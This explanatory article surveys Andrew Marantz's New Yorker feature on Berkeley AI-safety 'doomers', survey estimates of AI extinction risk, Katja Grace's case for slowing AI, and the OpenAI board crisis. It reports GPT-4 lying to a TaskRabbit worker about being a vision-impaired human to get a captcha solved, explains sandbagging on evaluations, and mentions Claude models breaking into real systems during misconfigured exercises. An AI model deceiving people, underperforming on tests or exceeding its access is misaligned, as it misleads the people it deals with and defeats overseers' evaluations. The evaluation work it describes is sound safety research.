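# Andrew Marantz's New Yorker article "Among the A.I. Doomsayers" (2024)

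## What is the article, and whom does it describe?

*Among the A.I. Doomsayers* (2024) is a feature article by the American journalist Andrew Marantz about people in and around Berkeley, California, who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could end humanity. The New Yorker published it online on March 11, 2024, and in the March 18 print issue as "O.K., Doomer", the headline given in *Last Week's New Yorker Review* (2024), a newsletter that covers each issue of the magazine. The print headline combines "OK, boomer", a phrase young people use to dismiss older people, with "doomer", an informal and often mocking word for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. The article is about 8,000 words, by the blog Boing Boing's count, which is long even for a magazine feature.

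Marantz is a staff writer at The New Yorker and has written for it since 2011, according to PEN America's *Andrew Marantz*. His book *Antisocial* (2019) concerns online extremists and techno-utopians and their effect on American public debate, so he had already reported on subcultures with strong and unusual beliefs before he came to Berkeley. The newsletter's reviewer says Marantz sets out such beliefs plainly without steering the reader, and thinks he did the same here. Covarrubias (2024), in *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the day the article appeared, also found that it takes no position on AI safety. Their agreement on this point is more believable because they judged the article very differently. This account of the article's content relies on other people's quotations from it and descriptions of it.

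### Rationalists, effective altruists and accelerationists

AI safety, in the sense that matters for the article, is research and advocacy to prevent serious harm from AI, above all the loss of human control over very capable systems. Much of the technical work is on alignment, making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Other researchers and activists work in what is called AI ethics, on harms that AI causes now or may soon cause, such as biased decisions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the AI-safety community, points out that commentators often set the two camps against each other. Marantz's subjects belong to the AI-safety camp, and most people in that camp came to it through two older movements.

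The rationalists are a community of people who want to reason better so that they can form accurate beliefs and achieve their goals. They read about cognitive biases and use Bayesian inference, a rule for how much new evidence should change the probability one gives to a claim. In *Rat Traps* (2024), Han traces their writing back to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog, and to LessWrong, the forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky spun off from it in 2009. Yudkowsky's essays there, "The Sequences", became the community's founding texts. Within a few years the forum's best-known writers, among whom Han names Katja Grace, had started their own blogs. In a 2024 survey of readers of Astral Codex Ten, the most popular rationalist blog, 35 percent chose the label "liberal", 30 percent "social democratic" and only about 20 percent "libertarian", though outsiders tend to take the rationalists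 for libertarians.

In 2000, nine years before he started the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky founded the organization that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. Readers who came to LessWrong for advice on clear thinking also found his arguments about AI there.

Effective altruism (EA) came to AI less directly. The movement tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, which in its early years mostly meant fighting global poverty with measures such as bed nets against malaria and pills against parasitic worms. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews with people in and around the movement to reconstruct how it arrived at AI. Effective altruists rank causes by how large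 a problem is, how far money or effort can reduce it, and how little others are already doing about it. AI safety scored well for size and neglect, but nobody could show that a donation would make much difference.

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran the foundation Open Philanthropy, declined to recommend a grant to MIRI. He shared many of its more controversial views, but he doubted that its staff had the rare abilities its mission required, and he noted that few people in a position to judge its work were endorsing it. Open Philanthropy reversed this position in 2015. By Karnofsky's account, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had persuaded him that no established field had the relevant expertise. If so, the doubts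 of mainstream researchers counted for less.

The foundation itself called the investigation behind the reversal "shallow". It consisted of informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm in public, so it was likely to reach the same view. Taillandier and colleagues conclude that the funders relied mainly on intuition about how much was at stake.

Longtermism is the philosophical view that the welfare of people who will live in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions made today. Suppose that a trillion people could still be born, and that a research project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. The project then saves a million lives in expectation, more than almost any health charity could claim for the same money. This result depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can measure. Effective altruists know this,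 and one told Taillandier and colleagues that such expected values are "kind of like magic numbers". The philosopher Peter Singer, one of the movement's main inspirations, has voiced reservations about putting extinction risks ahead of poverty.

By the time Marantz was reporting, the two movements overlapped so much that *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats them as parts of a single community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Web forums and career advice draw people in, and forecasts, research papers and prize competitions give them common work. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay from inside the movement, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who have since dropped that label and say only that they work on AI safety. The name "effective altruism" had also picked up some unwelcome associations by March 2024, after the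 cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor, collapsed and OpenAI's board failed in its attempt to remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

The doomsayers' opponents are the accelerationists, whose movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, takes its name from effective altruism but reverses its message. Its supporters want AI built faster, expect technology to solve problems such as poverty and disease, and regard fear of extinction as an obstacle. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted under the name BasedBeffJezos, co-founded the movement, and many of its followers treat the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) as their creed. In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute had called on AI laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The New Atlantis'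 *Tech Strikes Back* argues that e/acc caught on well beyond AI circles because it opposed public worry about the technology industry in general, not just AI safety. That would explain why many of its supporters have no connection with AI.

### What p(doom) measures

People in these circles ask one another for their "p(doom)", their estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. The term borrows the notation of probability theory, where p(X) is the probability of X. It seems to go back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong. It spread in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, when prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the danger.

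Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put his p(doom) below 0.01 percent in April 2024, while Yudkowsky's is above 95 percent. Some of the spread in people's answers reflects real disagreement, but people also answer different questions, because "doom" has no agreed meaning. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, gave two estimates in 2023 that could each count as his p(doom): about 50 percent that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20 percent that AI takes over.

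Some estimates give the overall chance of a catastrophe, while others give the chance if people build AI that surpasses them. *New Yorker article on AI debate* (2024), a blog post, quotes a definition of the second kind from Marantz, in which p(doom) is the chance that AI will destroy everyone "if AI does become smarter than people". The two kinds of estimate can differ widely. Bengio's estimate of 20 percent, from July 2023, included only an even chance that AI would match human abilities within a decade. If he had assumed that it would, the same reasoning would have given a much higher figure. A p(doom) with no definition or time frame therefore conveys little beyond a general level of alarm, and some critics think its main use is to signal that the speaker belongs to the group that takes the question seriously.

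### Katja Grace and AI Impacts

Grace is the person Marantz follows most closely. She founded AI Impacts with Christiano in 2014, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts*, and is its lead researcher. The project works from MIRI's offices. In AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), a podcast interview, she said it researches high-level questions about the future of humanity and AI, and organizes what people already know about them in an accessible form. These questions include whether there will be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, and whether humanity runs a large risk of extinction. AI Impacts adds more practical questions, such as how much warning people would have before a disruptive change. It says one reason for the project is that public discussion of these matters is fragmented and not very credible.

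Katja Grace trained in philosophy, economics and human ecology, not computer science. She is best known for surveys of what AI researchers expect, and has also written an essay on whether the world should slow AI down. Her own page, *Katja Grace*, mentions one of the most discussed scientific papers of 2017 and a place on Time magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Her job is to collect and weigh other people's estimates, which makes her a less obvious choice for a profile than Yudkowsky, for whom she used to work and whose p(doom) the article gives as ninety-nine percent.

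### What the article contains

The article opens with Grace in West Berkeley, in lines that RealClearBooks (2024) reprinted. Much of what readers quoted from the article is conversation. In one scene, Grace and a neuroscientist who has long worked on copying the human brain in software discuss whether written English needs more punctuation marks. Nearby, two computer scientists, both named Daniel, argue about "capabilities elicitation" and "sandbagging". One is a graduate student who hosts podcasts, and the other left OpenAI for a nonprofit that works on safety.

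Marantz briefly explains the terms "capabilities elicitation" and "sandbagging." Capabilities elicitation is the problem of getting an AI model to show everything it can do. A test records only what the model did, and a better prompt or more time might have brought out more. Sandbagging is the possibility that a model makes itself look weaker than it is. If a company relies on test scores to decide whether to release a model, incomplete elicitation or sandbagging could lead it to mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

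The fullest summary of the rest is in the post *New Yorker article on AI debate*. It was written by a lay reader and is unreliable on the concepts (it confuses p(doom) with the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine that can do any cognitive task a person can), but it quotes Marantz at some length. He presents the Berkeley scene as a "subculture" with its own factions and vocabulary. By his count, "a few hundred people" work full time on preventing an AI catastrophe. Some advise governments or companies on policy and others do technical research, but all worry that superintelligent machines will arrive before anyone knows how to align them. His count is about right for its time. Estimates put the field at about 400 full-time workers in 2022, about 300 of them in technical research, and about 1,100 in 2025.

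The article also tries to show outsiders why these people are worried. Boing Boing quotes its account of a test of GPT-4 before release, for which OpenAI had hired outside experts to find out how much mischief the model could do. When a captcha, a visual puzzle meant to keep bots out, blocked the model from a website, it hired a worker through Taskrabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked whether the client was a robot. The testers had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should hide what it was and invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the captcha. Marantz notes that no one regards GPT-4 as an AGI. The Boing Boing writer is more worried about jobs than about killer machines, but this passage gave him "a serious chill".

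Marantz contrasts the worriers with the accelerationists, who dismiss talk of extinction as "a kind of mass hysteria". They look forward to interstellar travel and the end of disease, provided that the worriers get out of the way. Among their names for the worriers, "AI safetyist" is fairly neutral, but "decelerationist", often shortened to "decel", is an insult. "Doomer" is usually an insult too, though some worriers use it for themselves when they feel especially pessimistic.

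## How do the claims about AI risk compare with the published evidence?

Nobody can check a p(doom) against past cases, so the evidence is indirect: what AI researchers expect, how people have handled other dangerous technologies, and what particular models do in tests. Katja Grace's survey covers researchers' expectations, and her essay on slowing AI down draws on past cases of restraint. The captcha story, which Boing Boing quotes from the article, comes from a test whose log the evaluators later published.

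### What AI researchers expect

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report what was, to their knowledge, the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. In October 2023 they emailed everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal, offering $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) replied.

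Nearly all of them answered a general question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were asked to assume that such machines will exist and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got a more direct question, chosen at random from three versions. In the basic version, respondents estimated how likely it is that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version specified a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third was the basic version with a limit of 100 years. The shares in the right-hand column come from the journal version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues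 published in October 2025.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control over AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, given high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

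The means are much higher than the medians because a few people gave very high answers. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 80 percent. The median is the middle answer, 5 percent. The answers add up to 144, so the mean is 16 percent, and more than half of that comes from the person who said 80. If that person had said 20, the mean would fall to about 9 percent and the median would still be 5. Four of the nine gave at least 10 percent, so these invented answers look a lot like the real ones in the table's first row.

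It is therefore accurate to report both that the median researcher sees a 5 percent risk and that almost half see a risk of 10 percent or more. IT Brew (2024) called the 5 percent an "average estimate", which most readers would take to be the mean, but the mean was about three times as high. All these figures are far below the 99 percent that Marantz's article gives for Yudkowsky. On the general question, only one respondent in ten saw at least a 25 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. But the median answer is hundreds of times higher than Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent.

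The survey answers depended on how the questions were worded, which Grace and colleagues themselves count as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. As the table shows, people asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave a higher median probability than people asked about extinction from AI advances in general. Loss of control is only one of the ways those advances could end in extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Some of the gap may come from a preference for round numbers, which lets a small shift in opinion move a median from 5% to 10%, but the mean was higher too. Wording affected the dates even more. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two milestones are close to the same thing.

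They also cite a more extreme case from a separate study. College graduates who first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower than other graduates did. Perhaps, then, researchers who write "5 percent" mean something far smaller. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace replies that someone whose true guess was 0.0001 percent would round it to 0 or 1, not to 5. She adds that many people gave 10 percent or more, and that it would be strange if they all meant tiny numbers. Her reply addresses rounding, but it does less to answer the worry that many respondents have no settled number at all, and here Grace mostly agrees with her critics. She does not consider the forecasts very reliable, but she thinks they are useful because they refute the common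 claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

The main press critique, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, suggested that the survey may have been biased toward alarm. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the 15 percent who did would not represent the rest. Such selection can have a large effect. When the organizers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The paper attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to a change in the wording and two more years of AI progress.

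Grace replies that the survey invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end, so the extinction questions did not drive people away. Her best argument is that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Alarm is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, so it is hard to believe that committed worriers produced the headline figure. This does not show how the 85 percent who did not reply would have answered, and Grace concedes that AI-safety researchers were probably more likely than others to take part. One skew that she could measure would tend to lower the figure, since people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often and had a median of 10 percent.

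Much of the survey funding came from Open Philanthropy, which also backs work on AI risk, so it is reasonable to ask about bias. Grace answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, and that a lot of the funding went to respondents to reduce bias.

Judging by Grace's own list of weaknesses, the phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is a more serious problem. Headlines in January 2024 gave a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but a respondent could also have been thinking of an outcome in which people survive but lose all power over their future. Grace says it is unclear how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low. In a 2022 study that covered only extinction by 2100, the median estimate was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with a strong record in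 general forecasting.

AI researchers worry more about other harms than they do about extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* summarizes a survey in which only 3 percent named extinction as their greatest worry, while 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent named misinformation. This is compatible with Grace's results, since someone can think extinction 5 percent likely and still worry more about harms that are nearly certain. Grace's respondents were most concerned about false information, and more than half thought that people's fears about future AI rest largely or almost entirely on misunderstandings of the research. Even so, 70 percent wanted society to prioritize AI-safety research more.

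These answers are now more than three years old. Grace ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described the results as "coming soon", and AI Impacts' blog lists a reanalysis of the 2023 data but no results from the new round. Those results are hard to predict. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date for machines that outdo people at every task moved 13 years closer, yet the median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5 percent, unchanged since 2016. Either researchers did not think that faster progress made AI more dangerous, or many people write 5 percent when they mean "unlikely, but not negligible".

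### Is AI development a race?

If a technology has even a 5 percent chance of ending in something like extinction, one obvious response is to develop it more slowly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complains that the AI-safety people around her had hardly considered this. They were willing to attempt the enormous task of aligning a superintelligence, but dismissed persuading people not to build one as hopeless. She does not claim to know that any particular slowdown would work, though her first guess is a strong "probably", and she wants people to think before they rule it out. She also notes that about half of the researchers surveyed were more pessimistic than she was.

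Katja Grace uses "slowing down" to include reducing funding for AI in general, shifting effort toward less risky projects, and halting certain kinds of work until someone can show that they are safe. She argues that such restraint is ordinary. Countries with very different cultures have all largely avoided human cloning and the genetic modification of people, without a treaty requiring it. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also doubts that economic pressure is as strong as people assume. Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

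Her argument against the idea of an unavoidable race uses a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. This is an arms race: whatever the other player does, building pays better. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is some chance that everything is destroyed and both players lose ten units. Her rules give these payoffs to the player in the first column:

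| You | The other player | No risk of destruction | 50% risk | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Holds back | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Hold back | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Build | Builds | −1 | −6 | −11 |

Whether AI is a race depends on how dangerous it is. If building AI is certain to cause destruction, nobody should build it. If the risk is 50 percent, each player's best choice is to do whatever the other does, so two players who trust each other can both hold back, and neither has a reason to start building.

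It also depends on the payoffs, which Grace says she made up. If *p* is the risk of destruction, the expected gain from building alone is 9 − 20*p*, which is positive for any risk below 45 percent. At the survey's median estimate of 5 percent, a lone builder would expect to gain eight units, and the game would be a plain arms race. But this is because the payoffs treat destruction as no worse for a player than defeat. If a player lost 1,000 units from destruction instead of ten, the expected gain from building alone would fall to zero at a risk of about 0.9 percent.

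The hardest objection for Grace concerns a rival who is already building AI. In her game, a player facing such a rival does better to build too at any risk below 90 percent, however terrible destruction would be, because the rival has already created the danger and a second builder doesn't increase it. Outside the game, the worry is that careful people will be the ones who respond to calls for caution, so that American companies would slow down while others would not, or the most responsible laboratories would fall behind the most reckless. Grace takes this objection from the blogger Scott Alexander, who had collected reasons to dislike a slowdown.

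Grace's reply is a second model, in which players divide their effort between speed and safety, and some of what one player learns about safety also protects the other. In one example, unaligned AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival puts no effort into safety, and half of your safety work carries over to the rival's system. Your best choice in the model is to put all your effort into safety, even though you are then certain to lose the race, because a safer rival is better for you than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system. The result depends on the rival using your research, which someone worried about reckless rivals will doubt. Grace calls her models flawed and claims only that the case for racing is far from obvious, and the models support that claim.

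Grace's historical cases support her argument less than she suggests. A country that cloned people would gain little and lose much respect, whereas a company that leads in AI can expect to make a lot of money well before any catastrophe. She points out that people don't need a treaty to stop them from eating sand, because nobody wants to. The same would be true of building AI if everyone agreed that it was very dangerous, but in 2023 the people building it did not agree. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 35 percent chose a slower pace than the current one and 38 percent chose a faster one.

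The idea has since become much more respectable. Three months after the essay, the Future of Life Institute published its call for a six-month pause. Grace added in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023) that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself. By September 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer and the company behind the Claude models, had written that it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", so that work on safety and security has time to keep up. Competitors would join such a slowdown and outsiders could check it, which addresses the problem of the reckless rival. The argument in late 2026 is thus less about whether anyone may propose a slowdown than about who could get the rivals to agree and make sure they comply, and Grace's essay offers little on verification.

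### What happened in the TaskRabbit test

The passage that Boing Boing quotes from the article presents the hiring of a Taskrabbit worker as GPT-4's own "work-around" for the captcha. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 includes an excerpt from the model's exchange with the worker, and Boing Boing (2023) listed much the same steps at the time. Both the passage and Boing Boing's 2023 account reproduce the words of the exchange accurately, but they barely mention the people who ran the test.

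ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, a six-page log from evaluators at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, shows that hiring a person was the evaluators' idea. Their prompt told the model that it could not solve captchas, that it wanted to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee, and that its task was to hire a human to open an account there. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a phone number, an email address, a debit card with $250 on it and a false name, Mary Brown. The model had no web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked according to its commands and sent back the contents of each page as text.

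Within this arrangement, the model wrote the job description, offered $20, picked a worker and explained what it needed, and the worker opened the account. When the model tried to log in, it met another captcha and proposed handing the problem to a second copy of itself. The researcher replaced that line with one pointing out that the worker knew how to solve captchas. The model then sent the worker a screenshot. The worker solved the captcha, but the site produced another, and the worker then asked whether the model was a robot.

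The model came up with the false answer itself, and the published log contains no instruction to lie. According to the article, the testers prompted it to reason out loud "at this point", but written reasoning appears throughout the log. However, the evaluators withheld the exact wording of their prompts, so readers cannot rule out some encouragement to lie. The model had also been told to use the name Mary Brown, so it was already posing as a person. Its excuse, a vision impairment, was close to the truth, since this version of the model could not process images.

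The deception did not get the model into the account. The worker solved the last captcha, but the model left a five-star review and a 10 percent tip before returning to the login page, and by then the captcha had expired. The researcher ended the test rather than bother the worker again.

*How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* finds "more holes than Swiss cheese" in the log. The criticism is fair if the test is supposed to show that GPT-4 could get past a captcha by itself, but ARC Evals do not present it that way. They explain that they let people help when the model got stuck on something that seemed fairly trivial, because they wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models, and that they stopped giving this kind of help in later work. The log does support the narrower claim that in early 2023 a language model could recognize that an honest answer would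 get in the way of its task, and could invent a lie that a stranger believed. A single run cannot show how often it would do this, and the log contains no sign of any aim beyond the one the evaluators had set.

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations during security exercises that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a stretch with no human turns in between. People had still set the task and had told the models that they had no internet access. But unlike the TaskRabbit test, the incidents show that a model can carry out a long series of harmful actions in the real world without a person to click for it or suggest the next step.

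## Did the FTX collapse and the OpenAI crisis weaken the AI-safety movement?

Marantz's article appeared sixteen months after FTX failed and less than four months after OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman. Both events hurt the people he was writing about. Effective altruism lost a very rich donor and much of its good name when FTX collapsed. After the board's failed attempt, people worried about AI safety lost most of their influence over OpenAI, the leading AI company, and they have not regained it. Politically, though, the movement was stronger at the end of 2026 than when the article came out.

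### What effective altruism lost with FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was effective altruism's best-known example of someone who set out to make as much money as possible to give it away. In February 2022 his circle launched the FTX Future Fund. According to Fortune (2022), the fund planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly up to $1 billion, in its first year and had awarded $160 million by September 1. FTX went bankrupt that November.

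The $160 million is the total the fund had awarded, not the amount recipients lost. Some had already received their money, though they feared the bankruptcy proceedings would force them to return it. Much of the total was also unrelated to AI. For example, the fund gave $10 million to a start-up working on a universal COVID-19 vaccine and pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on poverty, disease and other global problems.

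The New York Times counted a larger sum, more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organizations. But $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic, which left about $30 million for all the others. The bigger loss was probably the money the fund would have given in later years. Even so, the field's full-time workforce nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so other funders and employers must have more than made up for the loss. Judged by money and staff, AI safety recovered quickly from FTX's failure.

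The damage to effective altruism's reputation lasted longer. In early 2024, the British magazine Prospect described effective altruism and longtermism as movements that Bankman-Fried had made famous while defrauding his customers. His fraud has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but effective altruists ask people to trust their judgment about risks that nobody can measure, and they had badly misjudged one of their largest donors.

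### How OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. Most of the directors were independent and held no shares in the business, so in principle they could put the mission ahead of profit, even if that meant firing the chief executive.

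On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, of a policy research center at Georgetown University. OpenAI (2023) justified the firing by saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples and did not mention a dispute about safety. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

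Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI team. Sutskever confirmed in court in 2026 that the directors had also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). On November 20, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Besides their loyalty, many had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion.

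Sutskever also signed the letter, and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman was chief executive again by November 22. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. OpenAI announced that Microsoft had received a seat as a non-voting observer.

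Prospect presented the crisis as a fight between doomers on the board and accelerationists, and on that reading the doomers lost badly. They had the legal power to remove the head of the most important AI company, but their decision to do so lasted only five days. An analyst quoted by CIO Dive thought business customers would prefer the new directors to academics and technologists who might have had "esoteric agendas". But Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

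### Was the dispute about honesty or safety?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, the month of Marantz's article. After reviewing more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people, the firm found that the old board had fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board's public statement had given its reasons accurately, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary describes the directors' motives but does not clear Altman of pushing staff to get around safety rules, though CIO Dive's analyst read it that way.

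Much more evidence came out in April 2026, when Marantz and the investigative reporter Ronan Farrow published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" in The New Yorker. The article runs to 16,000 words, according to *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). The reporters had spoken to Altman and more than a hundred other people. They had also obtained a dossier on Altman that Sutskever compiled for the board in 2023 and, according to Tech Brew, more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz says that the memos contain no single "smoking gun", only a pattern of behavior that takes a long article to explain.

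Some of the complaints about Altman concern only honesty and would matter at any company. He allegedly offered the same job to two people and told colleagues contradictory stories. Mira Murati, the technology chief who briefly replaced him, testified that he was "creating chaos" by telling different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

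Other complaints concern how much computing power OpenAI gave to safety work. In mid-2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, whose job was to keep AI much smarter than people under control. According to the investigation, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on the team or closely with it put the real share at between 1 and 2 percent, and a researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained, and Murati told him that the promise had never been realistic. OpenAI denies that it kept the better hardware for profitable work.

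The most serious allegations combine the two. OpenAI's charter said that if another group came close to building AGI safely, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Amodei made this clause his first demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, then discovered that the contract let Microsoft block any merger. According to Amodei, Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman does not remember this. The investigation also found that Altman failed to tell the board, during hours of briefings, that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India without a required safety review. McCauley heard about it from an employee as she was leaving a meeting.

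These episodes show that WilmerHale's finding can be correct even though the dismissal had a lot to do with safety. The directors' job was to make sure that a dangerous technology benefited humanity, and they depended on the chief executive for information. Toner testified that the reason for the dismissal was a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty, candor and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley said that the board doubted it could trust what Altman was telling it, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Sutskever objected that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI", a quotation that Fortune (2025) repeats from earlier reporting. The directors thought the head of such a company had to be unusually trustworthy and that Altman was not, so it is misleading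 to describe the crisis as cautious directors stopping a reckless product launch.

Some of the witnesses now compete with Altman. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Sutskever and Murati have each founded an AI company. But Amodei took his notes and Sutskever compiled his dossier while they were still at OpenAI. Sutskever told the court that he owned about $7 billion of OpenAI, so his testimony was not obviously in his financial interest. Mowshowitz, who is very critical of Altman, thought the investigation was mostly fair but sometimes framed facts to look suspicious.

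Altman denies the central charge. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he spoke of "misunderstandings". He has conceded some other criticisms, writing in a blog post quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman's weekend* that he was not proud of being "conflict averse", or of handling the conflict with the old board badly. The trial did not settle who was right. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had accused Altman and Brockman in a lawsuit of betraying the company's charitable mission. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

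### The movement's influence since 2024

The movement clearly lost influence inside OpenAI. Six months after Altman's return, several prominent insiders quit and accused the company of abandoning its principles (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI closed its superalignment team in 2024 and later closed Campbell's team, which studied the risks of AGI. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", though he said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When they asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

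Some of this weakness existed before the crisis. OpenAI promised the computing power in mid-2023, when Sutskever was still on the board, and Amodei's group had left in 2020 because it had lost the argument. Even with a sympathetic board, the safety staff had little control over how the company spent its money.

The movement's influence in Washington also declined. Altman had urged the Biden administration to regulate AI more strictly, but on the first day of his second term, Donald Trump backed OpenAI's plans for huge new data centers. According to Farrow, safety has largely "fallen out of favor in Silicon Valley and Washington".

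In early 2025 Ben Landau-Taylor, who had long moved in rationalist circles, argued in Palladium Magazine that the doomers' strategy had failed. He cited their part in creating the companies they now fear. DeepMind's first investor met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute, and Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. He also thought that lobbying could backfire, since a government persuaded that AI is immensely powerful would develop it for the military. He believed that the only policy most doomers agreed on was slowing AI down to "buy time", and that they had little idea what to do with that time.

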